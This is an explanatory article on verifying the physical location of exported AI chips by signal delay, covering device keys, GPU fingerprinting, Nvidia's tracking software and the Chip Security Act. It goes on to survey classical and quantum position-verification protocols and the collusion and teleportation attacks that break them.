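The GPU usually doesn't communicate with the network itself. An unsigned implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that the server's ordinary processor (CPU) has to handle the exchange for it. The note says the CPU should only pass on messages the GPU has signed, and must have no way to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Otherwise, the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU, while the GPU could be anywhere.

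The timed reply therefore has to include something that only the GPU can produce, such as a signature on the fresh challenge or a response that depends on secret bits inside the GPU. If the CPU answers the timed message and the GPU's signature follows a second later, the timing does not show where the GPU is. Some newer products combine the CPU and GPU in one unit, which limits how far apart they can be.

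### What has to be true for the check to work

The device key must stay in the chip, because another device that held the key could answer from a permitted country. No distance-bounding protocol can detect an accomplice who knows the prover's secret. According to James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, Nvidia's documents show that the key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. That would stop most smugglers, but perhaps not a government that wanted thousands of chips. Nvidia did not design the security features around the key to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, which smugglers have.

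Landmarks must truthfully report their own positions and the times they measure. Methods that estimate a position from many landmarks can tolerate a limited number of false reports. IAPS cites research in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated position by about 700 km. If a verifier clears a chip after one fast reply reported by one landmark, a single false report is enough to clear a chip wrongly. The verifier could instead require fast replies reported by two landmarks under separate control. The anti-smuggling check needs no landmarks inside the forbidden country, where local authorities could tamper with them.

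A location check requires the chip to have power and a network connection. A chip in a crate can't sign anything, and smugglers usually divert chips in transit. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, and O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between this practice and location checks as an open question. A regulator has to decide in advance how to treat chips that don't respond. If there are no consequences, a smuggler can disconnect the chip, but if the regulator treats every unresponsive chip as smuggled, it will accuse many owners whose chips are broken or idle.

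Finally, the check has to be repeated, because a reply shows only where the chip was at that moment. A chip that passes in Singapore on Monday could be in China by Tuesday evening. A failed check also needs repeating, because network delays vary. The unsigned note recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern.

### Recognising a chip without a key

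If someone might extract the key, the verifier could try to identify the chip by tiny physical differences that arise during manufacturing, as Tee and Happel (2026) propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes these processors race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order differs slightly between chips, even of the same model, so it serves as a fingerprint.

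The landmark sends a random number, called a seed, with each challenge so that the owner can't record one fingerprint and replay it from anywhere. The seed determines which parts of the chip take part in the race and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer records its fingerprints for many seeds, and the landmark uses each seed only once.

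Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of each ten runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two. The closest record belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%), which is the "up to 100%" they report.

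This is a promising result for such a small test. A real system might have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and many more of them would have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel say they still need to check whether fingerprints remain stable as chips age, change temperature or lose power. They also have no proof that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip or make the program run faster. Daily checks for five years need about 1,800 seeds, and with eight runs for each, the manufacturer would have to run every chip for about 12 hours to record its fingerprints before selling it.

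The program's speed is the harder problem for a location check, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. The verifier has to subtract the expected running time, since otherwise the distance bound would be 435,000 km, farther than the Moon. An adversary who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to put the chip more than 4,300 km beyond the calculated limit. Tee and Happel recognise that optimisation or overclocking could produce this kind of gain. To keep the error below 1,000 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within about 0.25%, whatever the owner did to the chip.

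*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a scheme that separates the two tasks, for customers who rent a GPU and can't use its device key. A small program measures how long each of the GPU's processors takes to reach different parts of the memory, and the pattern serves as the fingerprint. The customer stores a summary of it with the network measurements in a certificate, which anyone can check later without a GPU.

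The researchers tried parts of the scheme on five rented GPUs of different models. One chip's pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program also distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different models, so the result doesn't show that it can tell apart two chips of the same model. The researchers rely on earlier work for that.

To locate one of the chips, a B200, the researchers used 169 probes of RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices around the world. They discarded one probe because its delay was too short to be possible from its registered position, which was probably wrong. The remaining 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be. The same method placed a V100 only within 270 km, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. In a test with 30 landmarks, the smallest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, and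 both the true location in Sofia and a false one in Reykjavik passed.

All these disks are drawn on the assumption that signals travel at no more than two thirds of the speed of light. For the B200, the nearest probe measured a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km at that speed and 118 km at the full speed of light. The difference hardly matters in the middle of a large country, but it could matter near a border.

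A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint and the timed reply are separate. The probes timed a connection to an open port on the host computer, which any machine at that address could have answered. The researchers say the fingerprint ties the reply to a particular GPU, but storing both measurements in one certificate doesn't show that they came from the same place, although it prevents anyone from altering them later. The scheme is therefore better suited to catching a careless or mildly dishonest cloud provider than a smuggler. The researchers call official attestation stronger where it is available.

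### How effective would it be?

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which IAPS first published in August 2026, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald compared ten ways to enforce the export rules. They rate delay-based checks "High" for effectiveness and "Not Invasive" for the access required. They call the method "Novel" because no export authority uses it yet. On-site inspections get the same rating for effectiveness but are much more intrusive and expensive.

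They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement. "High" means that the method is difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a state, while "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor has ways around it. Yet they write that adversaries could speed up or slow down replies, or take over landmarks. IAPS concluded in 2024 that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably evade the check. By their own definitions, "Medium" seems to fit the evidence better. A higher rating would need a test in which a capable team tries to defeat a working system.

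They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The second estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. Brass and Aarne originally estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough to tell whether chips were outside forbidden countries, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the value of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, which was $5 billion to $7 billion according to an estimate cited by CAIS Action Fund.

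Avellar and Grunewald don't expect any single method to be enough. They would use delay checks as a continuous first test, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also suggest asking an owner to send a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would show that the chip itself is still in the country.

Inspections can fail as well, but inspections and delay checks can each catch some deceptions that the other misses. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left. A dummy server can't sign a challenge, so a delay check would have shown that something was wrong. If someone instead uses a stolen key to answer challenges for missing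 chips, an inspector can find that the building is empty.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking for more than a year, but Avellar and Grunewald report that the company confirmed it was developing its own software to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The software was to appear first on Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to use it.

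On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence software, previously optional, would become mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for audits by the US government. She doesn't explain how it determines a location, so it is unclear whether it would meet the conditions above. If it uses Nvidia's own servers as landmarks, the government would also have to trust Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it sells.

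Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill unanimously in March 2026. On 4 December Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

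The act may not lead to timing checks, because the Commerce Department decides which method to require. The committee's version gives the department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism", which must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion as far as practicable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that measuring delay is only one of about four options and that periodic on-site audits are another. Eastland similarly describes the version for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

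Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also worries about the word "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors will arrive can move things beforehand. She thinks a year is too long. The bill's first version allowed only 180 days.

### Who objects, and why

Supporters of tracking generally accept that a determined government could defeat it. But they argue that tracking would still mean smugglers needed more money and skill, made mistakes and sometimes got caught. Brass and Aarne compare the system to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses some spam.

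An imperfect system helps more if the cost of evading it rises with the number of chips. If each chip needs separate, delicate laboratory work, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to spend a huge amount. But one private fast link can serve a whole data centre, so its cost per chip is trivial. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger for a system that uses the full speed of light, because a fast link doesn't help there and the smuggler has to attack the keys or the landmarks.

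In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association and others called the requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress to study their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article also reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track chips. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. It has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though software that works for cooperative customers hasn't yet been shown to work against smugglers.

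The security objection is harder to dismiss. Nvidia has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and Chinese officials have questioned whether they do. Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let US authorities read private messages. CAIS Action Fund replies that a delay check does not reveal what a chip is computing and that the owner would control the software. The version of the bill the group describes also included a statement that nothing in it requires a kill switch.

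That answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, but other security worries remain. Software that answers outside messages can have bugs, and a bug in firmware would affect every chip that runs it. CAIS Action Fund points out that the chips already use similar channels for attestation and monitoring, so a location check would add little new risk where those channels are in use. Data centres that stay off the internet would have to open such a channel, but the bill offers them audits and certification as alternatives.

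Foreign customers may also dislike chips that report to an American company, whatever the software does. Transformer notes the fear that some would switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters expect the opposite, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ban exports to whole regions.

### Chips for rent

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting computing time in a data centre in Malaysia. The company sends its data over the internet and receives a trained AI model in return. The chip stays at its registered address, and every location check correctly places it there. The Standard describes such rentals as a growing workaround for Chinese AI companies. If tracking makes smuggling harder, more of them may rent.

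Stopping remote use of chips requires rules about customers. Avellar and Grunewald noted that, as of July 2026, the main US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access. In November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, where Chinese companies had been renting them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access itself. The AI Overwatch Act, approved for the defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, also contains provisions against remote use by Chinese AI companies.

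To enforce such rules, a regulator has to find out who is using a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power each cloud provider supplies to each customer. A customer could split its work among several providers or hide behind a front company, so they think the providers would have to share information. The auditors would have to rely mainly on the providers' logs and billing records, which a landmark cannot check.

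## Can several cooperating devices fake a position?

The location check for AI chips depends on a device key, so anyone who extracts the key can defeat the check. A device that could prove its position without a secret would avoid this weakness. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues asked whether that is possible. In one of their examples, the Pentagon sends a classified message to an American base in South Korea. An enemy who breaks into the base's computers may capture the key, so the Pentagon also wants a guarantee that whoever reads the message is physically at the base.

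In one version of position verification, a prover claims to be at a point P between two verifiers on a line, inside a triangle of verifiers on a map, or inside a triangular pyramid of verifiers in space. The verifiers can communicate secretly with each other, and so can the attackers, who know the protocol and may be anywhere except P. Since the prover holds no key or password, an attacker's device can do anything an honest one can.

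Chandran and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind is secure if it uses non-quantum messages. Their attack also defeats the triangle method of Čapkun and Hubaux, which assumes that a single device answers all the verifiers.

### Two attackers on a line

Two verifiers sit at opposite ends of a straight line, with P between them. The western verifier sends a random string x and the eastern verifier sends a random string y, timed so that both reach P at the same moment. The prover must compute a published function f(x, y) and immediately send the result to both verifiers. If a single device were anywhere else, its answer would reach at least one of them late.

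Suppose there is now one attacker on each side of P. We measure every distance by the time light needs to cover it. The western verifier is at 0, the eastern verifier at L, the claimed position at p, and the attackers at a and b, where a < p < b. The clock reads zero when x and y meet at P, so the western verifier sent x at time −p and the eastern verifier sent y at time −(L − p). An honest prover's answer would reach the western verifier at time p and the eastern verifier at time L − p.

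Each attacker intercepts the string that comes from its own side, keeps it, and sends a copy to its partner:

- The western attacker receives x at time a − p. The copy takes b − a to cross the gap and reaches the eastern attacker at b − p.
- The eastern attacker receives y at time p − b, and the copy reaches the western attacker at p − a.

Both attackers now know x and y, so both compute f(x, y) and reply. The western attacker's answer reaches the western verifier at

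(p − a) + a = p

and the eastern attacker's answer reaches the eastern verifier at

(b − p) + (L − b) = L − p

which are exactly the times at which an honest prover's answers would have arrived.

For example, suppose the verifiers are 3,000 metres apart and P is 1,200 metres from the western one. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the western verifier sends x at −4 microseconds and expects an answer at +4, while the eastern verifier sends y at −6 and expects an answer at +6.

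| Time (microseconds) | Attacker at 900 m | Attacker at 1,500 m |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Receives x, sends a copy east | Receives y, sends a copy west |
| +1 | Receives y, sends f(x, y) west | Receives x, sends f(x, y) east |
| +4 | Answer reaches the western verifier | |
| +6 | | Answer reaches the eastern verifier |

If the verifiers broadcast their strings, the attackers don't have to contact each other during the protocol. The original y passes the western attacker just when the copy would have arrived, so that attacker only has to remember x and wait for y.

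### More dimensions and longer protocols

In three-dimensional space, the attackers choose a sphere around P that is small enough to contain no verifier. They put one device wherever a straight line from a verifier to P crosses the sphere, so four verifiers require at most four attackers. Light takes time r to travel from the sphere to P. When an attacker intercepts a message, it sends a copy to every other attacker and delays each copy, including its own, so that they all have the message exactly 2r after the interception. This is always possible because light takes at most 2r to travel between any two points on the sphere.

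The same message would have reached an honest prover r after the interception, so each attacker can run a complete copy of the honest prover's program, always r behind. Each attacker is also r closer to its own verifier than the honest prover would be, so its answers arrive on time. It sends them with a directional antenna so that the other verifiers don't receive them. The attack works for any number of rounds, and if the program needs random numbers, the attackers agree on them beforehand.

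The proof assumes that the attackers' link is straight and carries signals at the speed of light. A slower link makes their answers late, but they can reduce the delay by moving closer together. Two attackers 20 metres apart who use ordinary fibre answer only about 33 nanoseconds late.

Basing the protocol on a harder mathematical problem doesn't help the verifiers, because the attackers never have to break a code or solve a problem that the honest prover couldn't solve. They only forward messages and run the prover's program in several places. The theorem therefore still holds when the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the attackers have ordinary computers. Liu, Liu and Qian (2021), in *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification*, add that it covers any protocol whose prover is an ordinary computer.

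The attack requires information that can be copied, because each attacker has to keep a message while also passing it on. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010) point out in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, which is why researchers turned to quantum protocols next.

### Why correct distances give a wrong position

Nothing in the attack travels faster than light, and both distance bounds in the example are true. The western verifier concludes that a device within 1,200 metres answered, and there is one at 900 metres. The eastern verifier concludes that a device within 1,800 metres answered, and there is one at 1,500 metres. P is the only point within both distances. But the verifiers can conclude that a device is at P only if the *same* device sent both answers, and the timing doesn't show that it did.

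Making the answer depend on both strings does not force a single device to do the work. Someone must bring x and y together, but the attackers can do this in two separate places.

Some internet services produce a similar effect without trying to deceive anyone. They use anycast, in which servers in many cities share one IP address, so landmarks in London and Tokyo can both get a quick reply. The landmarks' disks usually don't overlap, which shows that there is more than one machine. An operator who wanted to fake a location could delay the replies until the disks met at the chosen place.

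### Giving the device a secret

The attack fails if only one device can compute the answer. Suppose f also depends on a key inside a chip that nobody can open or copy. The attackers can still intercept x and y, but they have to send both to the chip and relay its answer, so the triangle argument applies again. If the chip is east of P, its answer reaches the western verifier late, however the attackers relay it.

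Chandran and colleagues mention this solution but set it aside because position would no longer be the only credential. Someone has to give every prover such a chip in advance, and a prover who can share the chip's key can place one copy on each side of P, an extreme form of terrorist fraud. The export checks on AI chips accept these limitations, so attackers without the key gain nothing by surrounding a location.

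### Sending more than the attackers can store

Chandran and colleagues' own solution is to send more data than the attackers can store. When all the devices are on a line, the western verifier broadcasts a very long random string X, and the eastern verifier sends a short key K that meets it at P. The key tells the prover which bits of X to send back to the western verifier. An honest prover needs very little memory, because it knows which bits to read as X goes by.

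An attacker west of P sees X go past before K arrives, so it has to choose what to store without knowing which bits K will select. Devices east of P can see X and K together, but anything they send back about X arrives too late. The answer can therefore depend only on K and what the western attackers stored. If the amount they stored is less than the randomness in X by a fixed proportion, their chance of answering correctly becomes negligible as K selects more bits. For example, attackers who store half the bits of X and guess the rest get each requested bit right with probability 3/4, so they get 100 requested bits right about once in three trillion attempts. The theorem also covers every other way of summarising X and any number of attackers, as long as the limit applies to their combined storage.

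This approach relies on the bounded-storage model, which the cryptographer Ueli Maurer had introduced, or on a close variant, the bounded-retrieval model. Buhrman and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who applied it to position checks, call this setting "relatively hard to justify in practice". Storage is cheap, and the attackers need to hold the data only briefly. An attacker 3 metres west of P has to delay the stream by only 20 nanoseconds to make it coincide with the key. At a terabit per second, that is 20,000 bits, which would fit inside about four metres of glass fibre. Chandran and colleagues rule out such attacks by assuming a limit on the total data the attackers store or pass to each other. They suggest that the verifiers could broadcast on many frequencies at once, or use something like an explosion, whose noise is easy to measure but hard to record in full.

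In three dimensions, the protocol needs four verifiers. One sends a short key K₁ and the other three send long strings X₁, X₂ and X₃, timed so that all four messages reach P at once. The prover computes K₂ from K₁ and X₁, then K₃ from K₂ and X₂, then K₄ from K₃ and X₃, and replies with K₄.

In *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017) point out that the proof places another restriction on the attacker. An attacker who receives several strings at the same moment may store information about each one separately but not the result of a calculation that combines them, a rule nobody could enforce on a real attacker.

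Brody and colleagues show that removing the restriction would solve an old open problem about communication. In that problem, each player has a number written on their forehead and can see every number except their own. The task is to find a function of the numbers that is easy to compute if the players can discuss it, but hard if each may send only one short message to a referee. The attackers are like these players because, when the strings meet at P, each attacker is still waiting for at least one string, since any point other than P is farther from at least one verifier.

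Two protocols get round this obstacle. In the simpler one, one verifier sends a long string and the others send short ones, and a hash of the short strings determines which bits of the long string the prover must return. Its proof assumes that the hash is a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. The other protocol doesn't need that assumption, but the prover has to read and process the whole string.

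A successful check also doesn't show where the next message will come from, so Chandran and colleagues designed protocols that leave the verifiers and the device at P with a shared key. This is harder than checking a position, because an eavesdropper can use the key even after working it out too late to pass a position check. For some positions inside the pyramid, the verifiers' signals all meet again at a point outside it, where an eavesdropper could get the key by following the honest prover's instructions. The verifiers have to reject claims to be at those positions. For other positions, cooperating attackers could still recover the key from the obvious version of the protocol, which uses four long strings, so Chandran and colleagues added a fifth.

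### Hiding or moving the verifiers

The attackers can reply at the right times only if they know where the verifiers are. In 2008 Čapkun and colleagues proposed keeping some verifiers hidden. A hidden verifier only listens, and checks whether the prover's signals come from the claimed distance. Helbing and Kuipers (2014), in *Position-Based Cryptography*, calculate that an attacker has about a 1.5% chance of passing by luck if the verifier may be anywhere within 100 metres, the required distance is 50 metres and the check tolerates an error of 1 metre.

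Chandran and colleagues found a way to locate the hidden verifier. An attacker claims its true position, but sends the claim meant for the hidden verifier in only half of the possible directions. If the system accepts the claim, the hidden verifier is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Each further attempt halves the remaining angle. After 15 attempts, the angle is about a hundredth of a degree, which gives a beam 20 centimetres wide at a distance of one kilometre. Repeating the search from another place gives a second narrow beam, and the verifier is where the two beams cross.

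The attack requires the attackers to learn whether each claim succeeded, which is hard to hide from them if success opens a door or unlocks a file. The system could limit the number of attempts, but several attackers can divide the search among themselves. If all devices share one limit, attackers can use up the attempts and lock out honest devices.

Verifiers that move are no safer if the attackers have enough devices. The attackers can form a ring around P so that one of them is always roughly in line with a verifier. By Helbing and Kuipers' formulas, about seven attackers in a ring 10 metres from P would, about 99% of the time, fool a verifier that moves randomly within a kilometre and tolerates an error of 1 metre.

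Helbing and Kuipers also mention a proof by Dziembowski and Zdanowicz that relies on noisy radio channels, where every receiver gets a slightly different version of each message. The proof assumes a limit on how good the attackers' receivers can be.

The verifiers could also assume there is only one attacker. Brody and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because wireless devices are small and cheap. Limiting the assumed number of attackers helps only if the limit is lower than the number of directions the verifiers' signals come from, but a group that can build one device can usually build four.

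### Where the attackers have to be

Despite the theorem, attackers can fake a position only if they have devices in certain places. In the example on the line, the western verifier expects an answer that depends on y by time p. The eastern verifier sent y at time −(L − p). That leaves a time of L, which is exactly how long light takes to travel straight from one verifier to the other. There is no time for a detour, so the device that computes this answer must be on the straight line between the verifiers and within the western verifier's distance bound. The same reasoning applies to the other answer, so the timing proves that one device was somewhere between the western verifier and P and that one was somewhere between P and the eastern verifier. An honest prover at P satisfies both conditions by itself.

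Real verifiers have to allow some extra time for processing and slow cables, and this widens the line into an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball, with the verifiers at its two focal points. If light could travel a distance s in the extra time, the ellipsoid extends sideways from the middle of the line by

½√((L + s)² − L²)

where L is now the distance between the verifiers. This grows surprisingly fast. With verifiers 3,000 metres apart, an allowance of 10 nanoseconds lets attackers stand up to 67 metres to the side of the line, and an allowance of one microsecond lets them stand 687 metres away.

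Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, worked out this region for a site at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where they built a quantum protocol with verifiers 195 metres apart. They compared it with a classical protocol that has the same delays. Their figures imply that the classical protocol would confine attackers to a region about 350 metres long, which extends well beyond both verifiers.

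With three verifiers, the region has some width even without delays, because P is no longer on the straight line between any two of them. In the earlier example, the verifiers are at the corners of a triangle, each 100 km from P at the centre. An attacker who answers one corner can be up to 14 km directly behind it, outside the triangle, and still receive the other verifiers' broadcasts early enough. Three attackers, one behind each corner, could therefore pass without any of them coming within 100 km of P.

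This region may still be small enough for some purposes. If all of it lies inside one country, the verifiers know that the attackers had devices in that country. But it always includes the verifiers, so a classical protocol can't single out a distant place. Kavuri and colleagues note that if the region may contain a verifier, an ordinary distance bound is enough to make it as small as the verifiers like. The Pentagon could put a verifier inside the base in South Korea, but it would then have to trust a machine in the same place as the computers it feared an enemy might break into.

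## Can quantum signals stop cooperating devices from faking a position?

The security of a quantum protocol depends on how much entanglement the attackers have. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so quantum signals looked like a way to defeat attackers who copy and forward messages, but entanglement gives those attackers another way to cheat.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

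A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum information. A single photon can carry one in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. A sender can encode a bit in either of two bases. In the upright basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, a photon at 45 degrees means 0 and one at 135 degrees means 1. A receiver who measures in the sender's basis gets the bit, but one who measures in the other basis gets 0 or 1 at random. Measuring in the wrong basis also destroys the original polarisation, so the receiver can't recover the bit by measuring again.

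A copying machine would get round this, but quantum theory rules one out. Write |0⟩ for a horizontal photon and |1⟩ for a vertical one. The diagonal photon that means 0 is a combination of both:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

A machine that copies horizontal and vertical photons correctly turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so this machine turns the diagonal photon into

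(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

But two diagonal photons would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

The machine has produced an entangled pair instead of two copies. A machine that copies one basis correctly therefore fails on the other, which is the no-cloning theorem.

### The simplest protocol

The western verifier sends a photon that encodes a random bit in a random basis. The eastern verifier sends the basis in an ordinary message, timed to reach the claimed position P together with the photon. The prover measures the photon in that basis and immediately sends the bit to both verifiers, who check the bit and its arrival time.

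Suppose one attacker is on each side of P. The western attacker gets the photon before it knows the basis. If it waits for the basis, the answer reaches the eastern verifier late, and if it forwards the photon to its partner, the answer reaches the western verifier late. If it measures immediately, it may choose the wrong basis. Its best option is to measure at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two bases, and share the result, which is the right bit about 85% of the time.

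In May 2010 Chandran, Fehr and colleagues proved that attackers could pass a round of this protocol at most about 89% of the time. Their chance of passing all of 200 rounds is less than one in ten billion.

### A proof with a hidden assumption

Adrian Kent had considered such schemes in 2002 under the name "quantum tagging". He and his colleagues filed a patent for one through HP Labs in 2004, but it was insecure. Robert Malaney independently published another in 2010 without a rigorous proof.

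Chandran, Fehr and colleagues offered a proof that their schemes were unconditionally secure, meaning secure against attackers with unlimited memory and computing power, assuming only that the laws of quantum mechanics hold. Three of the five had helped to prove the year before that position verification is impossible with classical messages, so quantum messages seemed to have made it possible.

Their proof implicitly assumed that the attackers share no entanglement when a round begins. Later in 2010, Kent, Munro and Spiller showed that attackers who do share entanglement can break the scheme. They suggested variations that their attack didn't break, and Lau and Lo proposed another scheme that they conjectured to be secure. Buhrman and six colleagues, including all five people who made the original claim, then found a general attack that breaks all of these schemes and any other possible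 scheme.

The original proof was mathematically sound for the attackers it described, but it wrongly assumed that they were the most powerful attackers physics allows.

### How teleportation breaks the simplest protocol

Quantum teleportation transfers an unknown state to a distant particle. The attackers share an entangled pair in advance. When the photon arrives, the western attacker measures it jointly with its own half of the pair and gets one of four equally likely outcomes. For one outcome, the eastern attacker's half now has the photon's original state. For the other three, it has that state with the encoded bit flipped in the upright basis, in the diagonal basis or in both. Until the eastern attacker learns the outcome, its half looks completely random, so teleportation carries no message faster than light.

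Normally, the receiver waits for the outcome and repairs the state before using it, but the eastern attacker has already intercepted the basis, so it measures its half straight away. This gives it a bit that is either correct or flipped. It sends this bit and the basis west, while its partner sends the outcome of the joint measurement east. Each attacker can then work out whether to flip the bit.

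In the example from the previous section, the attackers were 900 and 1,500 metres along the line. Here they would both measure at −1 microsecond and receive each other's results at +1, and the correct bit would reach both verifiers exactly on time. *Quantum position verification in one shot* (2025) notes that one entangled pair per qubit is enough to break the protocol perfectly, even if the verifiers send many qubits at once.

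### An attack on every protocol

This attack is easy because the alterations only flip the answer. A more complicated protocol might require the prover to apply an operation U to several qubits. If teleportation alters the qubits before U acts on them, a simple flip afterwards may not correct the result.

Buhrman and colleagues solved this by adapting an idea from the physicist Lev Vaidman. One attacker teleports n qubits to the other, who applies U without waiting to learn how the teleportation altered them. With probability 1/4ⁿ it didn't alter them, and the attackers are almost finished. Otherwise, they teleport the state back and try again with an operation that undoes the error. The attacker applying that operation doesn't know which error occurred, because no message has had time to arrive. The attackers therefore set aside a separate supply of entangled pairs for each possible error.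 One attacker uses them to carry out every possible repair, and the other knows which repair is right. After enough attempts, they exchange one round of ordinary messages and make a simple final correction.

Each attempt multiplies the number of supplies of entangled pairs, and the number of attempts the cooperating devices need grows exponentially with n. The number of pairs therefore grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

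*Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography* (Beigi and König, 2011) reduced this to a single exponential by using port-based teleportation. The receiver holds many particles, called ports. The state appears almost unaltered in one of them, and only the sender learns which. The receiver applies U to every port, then keeps the right one and discards the rest when the sender's message arrives. The state needs no correction.

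If each attacker starts with n qubits, the new attack needs a number of entangled pairs proportional to n·2⁸ⁿ. For ten qubits, that is about 10²⁵ pairs, ignoring a constant factor. No one could supply that many, but the laws of physics allow it. A quantum protocol therefore cannot be secure against attackers limited only by those laws, though it may still be secure against all real attackers.

### How much entanglement do attackers need?

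An attack puts an upper bound on the entanglement needed to cheat, and a security proof puts a lower bound on it. Designers want a protocol whose lower bound is more than any attacker has, while the honest prover handles only one qubit.

*A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks* (Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman, 2021) shows how longer classical messages can help. The western verifier sends the qubit and an n-bit string x, and the eastern verifier sends another n-bit string y. The prover computes a published function f(x, y), which is 0 or 1 and determines the measurement basis. In another version, f(x, y) determines which verifier should get the qubit back, so the prover only has to let the photon through or reflect it with a mirror.

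They proved that both versions are secure if each attacker holds at most n/2 − 5 qubits at the start of a round and the function f is chosen at random. Before the attackers' messages cross, their shared state determines how they can respond to each pair of strings. Attackers with few qubits have a limited number of essentially different strategies, and each strategy fits one function. There are far more functions than strategies, so almost certainly no strategy fits a randomly chosen function well.

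But a random function has no short formula, so the prover needs a table with an entry for every possible pair of strings. With 20 bits from each verifier, the table has 2⁴⁰ entries and takes up a terabit of memory. The proof then covers attackers with up to 5 qubits each. With 100 bits from each verifier, the proof would cover attackers with up to 45 qubits each, but the table would have more entries than the Earth has atoms.

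The guarantee is much weaker for functions with a short formula, such as the inner product, which counts the positions where both strings contain a 1 and checks whether the total is odd. For n-bit strings, the proof then covers only log₂(n)/2 − 5 qubits per attacker, so the strings must have at least 4,096 bits for it to cover one qubit each.

| How the prover gets the basis | Proved secure if each attacker has | Enough to cheat |
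|---|---|---|
| A verifier names it | No shared entanglement | 1 pair per qubit |
| Random function of two n-bit strings | At most n/2 − 5 qubits | About 2ⁿ pairs |
| Inner product of two n-bit strings | At most log₂(n)/2 − 5 qubits | At most about 2ⁿ pairs |

The figure of 2ⁿ comes from the best general attack that Bluhm and colleagues knew of in January 2023, and they left open whether the proved minimum could rise to match it. The figure can only fall as people find better attacks.

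Kavuri and colleagues describe the n/2 − 5 result more cautiously, as a limit on the total of the attackers' quantum memory, classical memory and classical communication. Classical memory and communication are cheap, and if attackers can use them without limit, the logarithmic bound is the strongest anyone has proved.

Other researchers have designed protocols with simpler calculations and studied the best attacks they could find. Chakraborty and Leverrier (2015), in *Practical Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, proposed a protocol for which the best available attack needs resources that grow exponentially with the number of classical bits. Das and Siopsis (2017), in *Practically secure quantum position verification*, reported a similar exponential requirement for their own protocol. Neither requirement is a proven minimum, so a better attack might need far fewer resources.

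### Photons that get lost or travel slowly

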